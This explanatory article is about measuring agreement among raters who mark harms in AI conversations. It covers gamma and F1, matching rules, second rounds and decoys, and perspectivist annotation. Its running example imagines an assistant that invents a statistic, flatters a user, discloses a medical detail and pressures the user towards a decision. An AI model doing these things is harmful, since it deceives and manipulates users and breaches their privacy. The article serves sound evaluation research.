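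The guidelines said little about where a passage should start and end or how many to mark, and students averaged anywhere from 3.4 to 10.0 per article. Alpha was therefore likely to be low even if the students had understood the articles in the same way. Card and colleagues also measured agreement on each article's main frame, which doesn't require marking passages, and it was much higher. An alpha of 0.08 is weak evidence that people see different frames in an article and better evidence that they don't mark exactly the same text.

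### Gamma, step by step

Mathet and colleagues designed gamma to avoid these problems. It compares whole marks instead of stretches of text, and it matches the marks and measures agreement at the same time.

The calculation begins with a cost for every possible pair of marks from different raters. The first part of the cost is positional dissimilarity:

positional dissimilarity = [(difference in starts + difference in ends) / (sum of the two lengths)]²

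If one mark covers characters 100 to 140 and another covers 110 to 150, the starts and ends each differ by 10 and the lengths add up to 80, so the dissimilarity is (20/80)², or about 0.06. Because the formula divides by length, the same shift between two 400-character marks gives a dissimilarity of only about 0.0006. Two marks of equal length that sit next to each other without overlapping have a dissimilarity of 1.

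The second part is categorical dissimilarity, which the researcher defines in a table of distances between categories, from 0 for the same category to 1 for completely different ones. "Flattery" and "pressuring tone" might get 0.5 if the researcher considers them related. The usual version of gamma adds the two parts.

A mark can also remain unmatched, with a penalty of 1. Leaving two marks unmatched gives a penalty of 2, so matching them is worthwhile only if their combined dissimilarity is less than 2. If A's "flattery" and C's "pressuring tone" cover exactly the same sentence in the transcript, the penalty is at most 1 for matching them and 2 for leaving them unmatched, so gamma would count them as one unit with two names.

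Next, the software looks for the best alignment, the set of matches with the lowest total penalty across the whole text. It has to consider all the marks together, because the closest partner for one mark may be needed for another match. A standard optimisation method finds the best alignment in under a second for three raters with 100 marks each, whereas trying every alignment would take far too long. The observed disorder is the total penalty divided by the average number of marks per rater.

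The software then estimates how much disorder chance would produce. It can cut a rater's marked text at a random point and swap the two halves, which preserves the lengths and order of the marks but stops them lining up with anyone else's except by luck. If the raters have marked several texts, it can compare marks from different texts instead, which Mathet and colleagues prefer. Repeating this a few dozen times gives a stable average, the expected disorder. Then:

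gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

Suppose A and B's marks on the invented statistic coincide exactly. That match adds 0 to the total disorder, while A's flattery mark and B's medical detail mark are unmatched and add 1 each. Dividing the total of 2 by two marks per rater gives an observed disorder of 1. If the transcript is long and the marks are short, shuffled marks will almost never match, so all four add 1 and the expected disorder is close to 2. Gamma is therefore about 0.5, the same as F1. The two measures give different results when boundaries or categories differ slightly, or when raters mark so much that many matches happen by chance.

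Mathet and colleagues tested gamma on simulated raters who made more and more mistakes. Gamma fell steadily towards 0 for almost every kind of mistake, whereas alpha for unitizing sometimes rose as the mistakes got worse. They designed the simulation for tasks where short units matter as much as long ones, which favoured gamma somewhat. A researcher who wants to know how much of a conversation is manipulative, rather than how many manipulative moves it contains, may prefer alpha because it gives longer units more weight.

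### Where gamma stops working

Gamma is undefined when one rater marks nothing, because there is nothing to align, so software has to skip the text. This is a problem for research on harms, where a rater who flags nothing in a transcript that worries another rater records the largest disagreement possible. Kasner and colleagues score those texts separately, as 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the number of marks the other rater made. The score is 1 if neither rater marked anything and 0.25 if one marked nothing and the other marked three passages.

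Gamma and alpha also require every unit to have a position. A missing warning has no start or end, and neither does a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user said last. Any-two agreement and F1 still work for such units if someone matches them by reading their descriptions.

James notes that F1 and gamma have no accepted scale of labels, like the "moderate" and "substantial" used for kappa, because their values depend so heavily on the task and on the tolerance for partial matches. They are most useful for comparing groups of raters who did the same task under the same rules.

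### Comparing people and models as annotators

In one such comparison, Kasner and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the same guidelines as human annotators for three tasks. In the first, annotators looked for errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that models had written from data. In the second, they looked for translation errors, which professional translators had already marked using Error Span Annotation. The third was to find uses of 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. The F1 score gave partial credit for overlapping passages, but only if they were marked with the same category.

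| Task | F1, models against people | Gamma, models against people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in texts written from data | 0.18–0.33 | 0.11–0.27 | F1 0.44, gamma 0.40 |
| Translation errors | 0.16–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 | Not reported |
| Propaganda techniques | 0.05–0.14 | 0.07–0.20 | Gamma 0.31 |

The figures for agreement between people are only a rough guide. The first comes from members of the research team, who marked 12 texts in common, and the last comes from the experts who created the propaganda dataset. Kasner and colleagues also compared the models with paid annotators who had passed a qualifying test. On the first task, the best models agreed with those annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are now more useful for understanding the measures than for judging what models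 can do.

Much of the low agreement on propaganda comes from disagreement about categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest F1 on that task, at 0.14, but the figure rises to 0.34 if marked passages only have to overlap and don't need the same category. Agreement also depended on how many passages a model marked. GPT-4o marked 2.4 per article, compared with the experts' 14.2, and its F1 was 0.05.

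The measures can also rank models differently. On translation, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than o3-mini on F1 (0.17 against 0.16) but lower on gamma (0.06 against 0.10). This may be partly because the measures cover different texts. The professional translators had marked no errors in 66% of the translations, so gamma could cover at most about a third of them. The gamma figures therefore don't show whether the models falsely reported errors in the rest.

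People and models each found genuine errors that the other missed, so low agreement did not mean that the models were usually wrong where people were right. The researchers checked 216 of the models' marks on the first and third tasks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% fully correct. They checked 108 of the paid annotators' marks on the first task in the same way and judged 45% correct. The models' correct marks overlapped with the human marks by only 24% when the category had to match, and by 51% when it did not. Only one researcher judged each mark, but the results are a reason not to treat one set of marks as the truth and everything outside it as a mistake.

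### Matching as a judgment

All these figures depend on how raters' marks are matched. A program can match highlighted text by position, but when raters describe harms or behaviours in their own words, somebody has to read two descriptions and decide whether they refer to the same thing.

People also disagree about which problems match. Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 50 novice evaluators to test the usability of a system and then match the problems they had found, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Evaluators' lists overlapped by a similar amount, about 40%, whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching. But the three groups "fundamentally disagree" about which problems are similar, and had reached similar totals by pairing different problems. A stable agreement figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the matching is sound.

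Discussion may not solve the problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær's evaluators were happier with matching in teams, which also seemed to improve agreement. But in *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), 45 novices merged four lists of problems into one, and there was no significant difference between those who worked alone and those who worked with a partner. Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers should treat matching as a way of making sense of the problems, and not assume that a correct matching exists.

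That view is reasonable for a team deciding what to fix, but a researcher who publishes an agreement figure still has to use some rule and report it. Only one of the usability studies reviewed in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* defined when two descriptions counted as the same problem. In most of the others, the researchers appear to have decided for themselves without describing how.

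The rule for matching marks can greatly change measured agreement. Wacholder and colleagues scored the same marks under two rules. The strict rule allowed the start and end of two marks to differ by up to five characters each, while the lenient rule required only an overlap of more than 10%. For the places where commenters responded to someone, average F1 was 0.48–0.56 under the strict rule and 0.79–0.85 under the lenient one. For the earlier passages they were responding to, it was 0.26–0.36 under the strict rule and 0.71–0.76 under the lenient one. The students who marked the text had mostly noticed the same exchanges but placed the boundaries differently.

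Researchers should calculate agreement under both a strict and a lenient rule, and write down both rules before seeing the results. For highlighted text, the strict rule might require nearly identical boundaries and the same category, while the lenient rule might accept any overlap. For harms that raters describe in words, the strict rule could require the same problem at the same point in the conversation, while the lenient rule could accept two descriptions if one change to the model would fix both. *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* tested several techniques with 52 novice evaluators, including a similar one that matched problems by their solutions. Two people should apply each rule independently and report how often they disagreed.

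If the flattery and the pressuring tone in the transcript come from the same sentence, they count as two concerns under a strict rule but as one under a lenient rule that accepts any overlap. Under the lenient rule, A scored that single concern 2 and C scored it 3.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct concerns | 4 | 3 |
| Mean any-two agreement | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Mean F1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
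| Mean gap in scores on matched units | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A decision about one sentence raises F1 by half and brings the raters' scores closer together, even though no rater has changed a mark. When the strict and lenient figures are this far apart, the raters may have noticed much the same things but disagreed about their boundaries or names. When both figures are low, the raters marked different things, and the analyst still has to find out whether they missed each other's concerns or saw them and thought them harmless.

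## Finding out why raters disagree

If A, B and C marked different things, a developer has four possible explanations to consider, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | How it could arise in the transcript | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | C reads past the invented statistic | More raters, or more time for each transcript |
| Misunderstanding the task | B thinks the job is to check facts and ignores everything else | Better instructions |
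| Ambiguous policy | The policy forbids manipulation without saying whether flattery counts | Rewrite the policy |
| Different values | A thinks an assistant may push a user towards a good decision, and C does not | Keep both views, or have the raters deliberate |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, draw similar distinctions, but they group oversight with misunderstanding as failures to carry out the task. Separating the two is useful because extra time won't help a rater who has misread the instructions. They also warn that ambiguity and values overlap. For example, a policy that asks for replies to encourage freedom and equality is vague, but making it precise means choosing between different people's ideas of both.

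Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, which lists five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. The table above has no row for impossibility. For example, a rater who can't see what happened before a conversation may have no sound basis for judging it, and clearer instructions will not provide one. Harvey and colleagues also point out that raters who all misread an instruction in the same way will agree, so high agreement does not rule these problems out.

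### Showing every rater the pooled concerns

In six of the twelve pairings of a rater with a concern in the transcript, the rater said nothing about the concern. The original table shows these as dashes. Suppose the developer runs a second round without saying who marked what, and all the raters stand by their own marks and answer as follows.

| Unit | A | B | C | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
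| Invented statistic | Marked | Marked | Endorses | 3 of 3 |
| Flattery | Marked | Rejects | Rejects | 1 of 3 |
| Disclosed medical detail | Endorses | Marked | Marked | 3 of 3 |
| Pressuring tone | Rejects | Endorses | Marked | 2 of 3 |

The raters endorse three of the six concerns they had not marked and reject the other three. If they answered sincerely, half the apparent disagreement was oversight. Mean any-two agreement rises from 0.22 to 0.67. The developer also learns that everyone objects to the statistic and the medical detail, although only two raters had marked each. The remaining disagreement is about the flattery and the tone.

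*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of this kind on a language task. Four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. The 500 items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, with no names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense.

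The annotators accepted 89% of their own earlier answers. In 188 of the 500 items, at least one label had lost the support of everyone who gave it. Agreement on the labels was initially 0.35, and rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed answers that annotators had given but no longer accepted. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because keeping only answers that other annotators accept removes some of the disagreement.

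Annotators who change their minds are also not always correcting a mistake. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and an annotator decided that this contradicted the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator later rejected this reasoning, but two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. Annotators reread their own answers next to everyone else's, so some may have been persuaded by a colleague's reason.

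People who mark freely also accept many concerns that they did not raise. Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, studied people who had marked arguments and attitudes in Swedish tweets and online forums. When only one annotator had marked an argument, the others often accepted the mark after discussion. Lindahl suggests that the annotators had been focusing on different things in the text. However, people in a discussion may also give way to the person defending a mark, which is a good reason to collect second-round answers privately.

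A second round can show whether oversight caused a disagreement, but not which of the other three causes did. A might reject the pressuring tone because A thinks the task covers only false statements, because the policy doesn't mention pressure, or because A sees nothing wrong with the tone. The developer has to ask A for a reason, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for every label. Reasons are also useful when raters agree. Three of Lindahl's annotators marked exactly the same passage about whether a three-year-old should be grateful to a step-parent, but their summaries differed over whether the child had nothing to be grateful for or was too young to understand.

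### Testing whether raters accept whatever they see

The second round counts an endorsement as evidence that the rater had overlooked the concern, but raters may endorse a concern simply because it is on the list. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators look for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets. Reviewers then saw the existing answers and either chose one or wrote their own. The reviewers agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators had agreed among themselves. Pastor and Oostdijk do not take this as evidence that the majority was right, because choosing an existing answer is easier than producing one, and they leave the reviewers' choices out of their agreement figures.

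A developer can measure this tendency with decoys, false units planted among the real ones. Riley and colleagues made theirs by choosing one or two words that none of three earlier translators had marked and labelling them as a major error. They mixed these decoys with the marks of the translator who had found the most errors, to make them less obvious. The median translator kept only 9% of the decoys in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but a few translators who kept many raised the average rates.

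The decoy rate gives a rough correction to the number of oversights. Let *e* be the share of silences that raters endorse in the second round and *d* the share of decoys they endorse. If raters endorse everything they had truly overlooked, and wave through the rest as often as they wave through decoys, then:

share of silences that were oversights = (e − d) / (1 − d)

In the transcript, *e* is 0.5. If the raters also accepted a quarter of the decoys, the estimate falls to 0.33, or two of the six silences instead of three. Six silences are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works for a few hundred. It should use each rater's own decoy rate where possible, because an endorsement from the one translator who kept most of the decoys would be very weak evidence.

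Good decoys for harms are hard to write. A random pair of words is easy to recognise as a false translation error, but some raters may think a plausible false concern is real. The developer could instead describe something that did not happen, such as the assistant revealing the user's address. That would identify raters who endorse concerns without checking the transcript, but not those who check it and defer to the list on matters of judgment.

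Riley and colleagues' experiment offers another check, because translators sometimes reviewed their own marks without knowing it. They deleted other people's marks more often than their own, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. That difference is a better estimate of disagreement between translators than the full deletion rate for other people's marks, since translators would have deleted some of those marks even if they had made them themselves.

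Raters' answers also depend on how much work it takes to reject a concern. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. When they had to correct every label they called wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. A second round that asks for a written reason only when raters reject a concern could therefore produce too many endorsements, so raters should have to give a reason whether they endorse or reject it.

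### Asking the same rater twice

Some disagreement arises because raters' own answers are unstable. If a rater would answer the same question differently next week, disagreeing with a colleague today may not reflect a difference in views. Researchers can test for this by asking the same person the same question again, but they seldom do. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found only 56 papers that reported such a test among more than 80,000 in a computational linguistics archive.

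In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, one of which was spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. Workers changed their own label 25.8% of the time, while two different workers disagreed 33.3% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people on these items could therefore come from unstable answers. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary items would probably get steadier answers. Even the most consistent worker changed 18.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers do not explain the result.

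Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat ratings would also reveal why raters disagree. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the item would be subjective. If they also change their own answers, the item would be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters would be doing poor work. The experiment did not support this. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these groups did not differ significantly in how much raters agreed with each other or with their own earlier answers. However, the sorting was unreliable, because the two researchers often disagreed about it, with a kappa of only 0.02 for one task and at most 0.47.

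Raters can also give consistent answers because they consistently misread the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of two annotators rating replies for helpfulness, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own ratings perfectly, even though they are answering different questions. Repeat ratings therefore cannot show whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because one of them has a lasting misunderstanding or their own interpretation of an ambiguous policy.

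They are better at identifying people with no settled opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on those annotators, but the new verdicts weren't necessarily more accurate. Some people may be inconsistent because they take both sides of a hard case seriously.

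Judgments about pairs of outputs can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgments were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Including some questions with an obvious answer helps distinguish inattention from uncertainty. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were, and some pairs were identical. The raters gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 cases, so they were evidently reading the replies. Yet when they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, compared with 19 for meaning and 18 for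 form.

### What three psychiatrists looked for

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study are a good test of how far these causes can explain disagreement among well-prepared experts. The replies came from four chatbots, and each psychiatrist scored every reply on eight factors:

- severity of potential harm
- likelihood of potential harm
- correctness
- relevance
- active listening
- empathy
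- boundaries, or how clearly the reply states the chatbot's limits
- actionability, or how practical and encouraging its next steps are

Before starting, the three spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice replies and discussing their differences.

The raters' agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. The correlation was lowest for boundaries and highest for active listening. With all factors pooled, it was 0.269, which means about 73% of the variation came from differences between raters and measurement error.

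The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. In both cases, their scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. Self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56) followed. They disagreed least about replies to people with ADHD (0.46). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

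In the interviews, A put safety first, while B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might drive a person away. C looked at whether a reply suited the user's culture and stage of life. (These psychiatrists are not the three raters of the transcript.)

Many of the differences followed a pattern, so raters overlooking things is a poor explanation for these results, as that would produce scattered differences. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

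Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical values, which more training could not reconcile. That is probably partly right, but the scores for boundaries also seem to reflect an ambiguous policy. The researchers could have asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. A and C would probably have agreed on both answers. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, but readers could have identified that disagreement, which they cannot do from a single score for boundaries.

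Some of the disagreement also comes from missing information. B said that a reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that two raters might imagine different patients. Adding a description of the user to each prompt would test this explanation.

Three raters, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how common any of these views is among psychiatrists, or whether someone else with A's outlook would score the replies as A did. Each scored every reply only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. They also described their priorities after finishing the ratings, and people can be poor judges of how they reached a decision.

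Jafari and colleagues describe C as strict throughout, with the lowest scores for quality and the highest for harm. But they also say that 5 was the best score on every factor. If so, C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm would mean that C saw less harm than the others did. Averages so close to the end of the scale also leave little variation between replies, which lowers the intraclass correlation even when raters give similar scores.

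The study is therefore good evidence that trained experts can disagree in consistent ways after preparing together, but weaker evidence that better questions would not have helped.

### Inferring a rater's rules from their labels

Interviews are slow, and raters may not know their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models to infer a rater's rules from existing labels instead. Each model is a small, readable approximation of how one rater decides whether a text is unsafe.

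The researchers first listed concepts that might affect safety. For the main version, they had GPT-4o pick out relevant words and phrases from a large safety dataset, then merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then recorded which concepts were present in each text, typically about ten. The concepts don't indicate whether a text is harmful, so any judgment about harm has to come from the rater's labels.

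The researchers then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present and labels the text unsafe if the total is high enough. The other learns rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions", and labels a text unsafe if any rule applies. Both versions treat a text as safe unless something in it counts against it. The researchers can compare two raters' models to look for rules that one rater follows and the other does not.

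The researchers tested the method on five language models acting as raters. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models correctly relied on drugs in the first and weapons in the second. They also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that supposedly made them unsafe. In most cases, the rater's verdict on the edited text matched the fitted model's prediction, though some edits only added a disclaimer.

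On new texts, the fitted models predicted the five raters' labels correctly 71–83% of the time for one dataset and 74–80% for another. The version with rules caught only 47–78% of the texts that a rater had called unsafe. On the first dataset, pairs of these raters disagreed about only 10–20% of texts, so the models' error rate for a rater was often higher than the rate at which two raters disagreed. A difference between two sets of rules may therefore be a modelling error, and researchers should check it against actual examples.

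Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using a smaller DICES set in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers fitted a model to each rater's labels, fitted another to labels from safety experts, and looked for rules that only the rater's model contained. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even when the chatbot replied safely.
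- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a misunderstanding of the task and the other two to an ambiguous policy, which did not specify whether changing the subject or asking a question was acceptable. These interpretations are reasonable, but the labels alone do not establish them. A rater who marks conversations with abusive users as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should not chat politely with such users. Either reason would produce the same labels and the same rules. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why.

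The same caution applies to the differences they found between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The two groups may differ in how much they value correcting falsehoods, or they may have read the instructions differently. The researchers say they are not claiming that age or any other group identity causes such differences.

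The method would also need changes to work with free marking. If it counted A's silence about the medical detail as a judgment that the detail was safe, A would appear not to mind such disclosures, even though A endorsed the concern on seeing it. The developer would need either the second-round answers or a statistical model that separates noticing a concern from endorsing it.

### Rewriting the policy and asking again

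The most direct way to find out whether a policy is ambiguous is to clarify it and see whether disagreement falls. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested ways of doing this for a codebook, the written definitions that annotators follow when assigning labels. Two experts had spent six months revising a codebook about tutoring methods. The researchers took its earliest version, had six language models use it to label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, and picked out the ones the models disagreed on most.

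Experts then labelled a selection of these cases and explained their choices, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. When language models applied the new version to other utterances, they matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook from the six-month revision. When experts instead answered general questions about the unclear definitions without seeing the cases, the match rate was 60.5% at best. Two automatic methods that rewrote the instructions without expert help did worse than the original codebook.

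These results suggest that disagreements are a good place to look for gaps in a policy, and that experts should explain their decisions on specific cases. But the annotators in the test were language models, so human annotators might gain more or less from the same changes. Annotators who match the experts have also learned the experts' reading of the policy, which other people affected by the system may not share.

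For that reason, a fall in disagreement does not always mean the old wording was the whole problem. Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the policy that counts flattery as a concern when it could influence a user's decision. B and C might now mark the flattery because the policy requires it, while still thinking it harmless. The developer can find out by asking them whether the flattery breaks the policy and whether they personally consider it a concern. If B and C answer yes to the first question and no to the second, they understand the policy but disagree with it.

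## Keeping each rater's judgments instead of one label

After the second round, A, B and C still disagree about two of the four concerns. A majority vote would keep the concern about the pressuring tone, which B and C share, and drop the concern about flattery, which only A holds, overruling A both times. Anyone who saw only the result would also think all three raters objected to the tone, as they did to the medical detail. Perspectivist annotation avoids this by keeping each rater's judgments instead of merging them into one label.

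The idea comes from research on language. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption that a sentence has one true interpretation, and proposed using a crowd's answers to show the range of reasonable ones. Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza and others developed this into a framework called perspectivism. In 2022 Barbara Plank reviewed how variation in human labels affects data, models and evaluation. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which collects and analyses individual labels, from strong perspectivism, which also trains and tests models on them.

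The best reason to keep individual judgments is that an analyst can calculate a majority from them at any time but can't recover them from a merged label. A majority vote may also overrule the raters who know most. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that true experts can be outnumbered on complex tasks. For example, if one rater in five has had an eating disorder and recognises advice that would encourage one, a majority vote could discard that warning every time.

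### What to collect and publish

The first decision is whom to recruit. Villate-Castillo and colleagues relay a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 raters per item, from varied cultures and backgrounds, because larger groups rarely show a significantly different level of disagreement. Three raters are far too few to estimate how common a view is. A two-to-one vote endorsing the concern about a pressuring tone is about as likely if half of all people would endorse it (37.5%) as if four in five would (38.4%). Even with 12 raters, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Comparing groups requires many more raters in each one.

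Even in a varied group of raters, one person can't represent everyone with the same background. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and warn against predicting an individual's answers from a group's average.

The developer then needs a record for every pairing of a rater with a unit. For the pressuring tone, it might look like this after the second round:

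| Rater | Shown the unit | Marked it unprompted | Endorsed it | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | – | The advice was good for the user |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | The user had no time to think |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | An assistant shouldn't push people |

Rater A's severity score is blank because A rejected the concern. Entering a zero would mix up whether something is a concern with how bad it is.

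The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, a series of competitions in predicting human disagreement, offer a model for publishing such data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that includes every annotation, the annotators' ID codes, the single label and the share of annotators who chose each answer. Annotators' personal details, such as age and gender, go in a separate file. Two of the four 2025 datasets also include annotators' written explanations. A developer using free marking would have to add the "shown" and "marked" columns, and should check whether the personal details could identify anyone, which is a real risk with only a handful of raters.

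Instead of taking a vote, the developer can report how many raters judged each unit, what share endorsed it, how the endorsers scored it and what reasons people gave. For the tone, the developer would report that two of three raters endorse the concern, with severities of 2 and 3, and that the third thinks it's acceptable for an assistant to press a user to take good advice. Reporting share and severity separately also prevents a low average from hiding a concern that one rater in twelve scores 5.

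### The case for a single label

A developer eventually has to decide whether the next version of the assistant will use that tone, and somebody has to answer for the decision. Publishing a range of opinions can be a way to avoid that responsibility. Single labels also make comparison easier. A regulator who wants to know which of two assistants discloses more private information needs one definition of a disclosure and one rate for each assistant.

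The most serious objection to perspectivist data is that it can preserve mistakes as if they were viewpoints. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement sometimes comes from careless work, ambiguity or missing information, and that these causes are hard to detect. One dataset in the 2025 shared task, for example, uses the first-round labels from *VariErr NLI*, including those that the annotators rejected when they later reviewed their own answers. A system that perfectly predicts the spread of these labels is therefore partly predicting errors.

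Some disagreement also disappears when the instructions are clearer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three people and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written instructions. The models tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that divided the people, and clarifying one vague set of instructions raised agreement among the people and between the people and the models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should first make their instructions as clear as possible, then allow for any remaining ambiguity. However, the three people were the researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, so the study could easily miss disagreements between people with different lives or values.

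Accountability and comparability are good reasons to publish a decision, but a developer can do so and still keep every rater's answers. It can name the person or committee that decides and publish the rule they apply to every model, such as "change the behaviour if at least 30% of raters who judged it endorse the concern". The objection that raters make mistakes is harder to answer, because it concerns the data themselves. Second rounds, repeat ratings and written reasons can remove some errors, but none of them reliably distinguishes a lasting misunderstanding from a different point of view.

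### Valette's criticism

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects to perspectivism on ethical and methodological grounds. His ethical objection is that it promises to respect annotators' opinions but leaves their working conditions unchanged. Annotation, which he compares to work on a production line, remains repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and can repeatedly expose people to harmful material. In his view, recording how minority annotators differ makes discrimination measurable but does nothing to fight it.

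Valette's methodological complaint is that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, and he argues that researchers who treat it as a truth about the text would also have to ask whether the person was tired, hungry or worried that day. He adds that judgments can vary because the work is arduous, particularly when annotators have to make many small ones. He would prefer researchers to assemble their texts more carefully, ask for fewer and more considered judgments, and use software to help analyse whole collections.

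Valette's point about working conditions has had some influence. Xu and Jurgens include fatigue and poor conditions among the causes of disagreement, and they separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. This distinction doesn't fully address Valette's point, because fatigue can also cause systematic variation. If every rater becomes less careful towards the end of a long session, a model could learn that pattern and reproduce it as if it were opinion. Developers can test for this by randomizing and recording the order of units, then checking whether disagreement grows during a session.

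The criticism about truth applies more to some units than to others. Whether the assistant invented the statistic is a matter of fact, and a rater who sincerely believes the figure is genuine is wrong. But raters' reactions are part of the evidence about whether the tone puts too much pressure on a user, because that depends partly on how people experience it. Aroyo and Welty's proposal also concerned the range of *reasonable* interpretations, so it allows some answers to be rejected, though somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that perspectivist work still faces practical and ethical challenges.

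### A test built around borderline requests

Most safety datasets contain many clear-cut cases, where keeping individual judgments makes little difference. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for requests that would divide people. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Other models tagged the resulting 62,612 prompts with the harmful actions, effects and human values they involved. A search algorithm then chose 150 prompts that covered a wide range of these tags. Of these, 64% came from the three middle levels of harm and only 2% from the two extremes.

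One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of a 100. Raters saw only the requests, not any model replies. Their ratings generally rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed more about prompts at the middle and moderately high levels. One divisive prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

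The content of a prompt predicted the ratings much better than the rater's background did. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when traits could act in combination. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings by themselves. Li and colleagues stress that these small effects are systematic. But the effects are far too small for a developer to guess what a particular person will find harmful from a demographic questionnaire.

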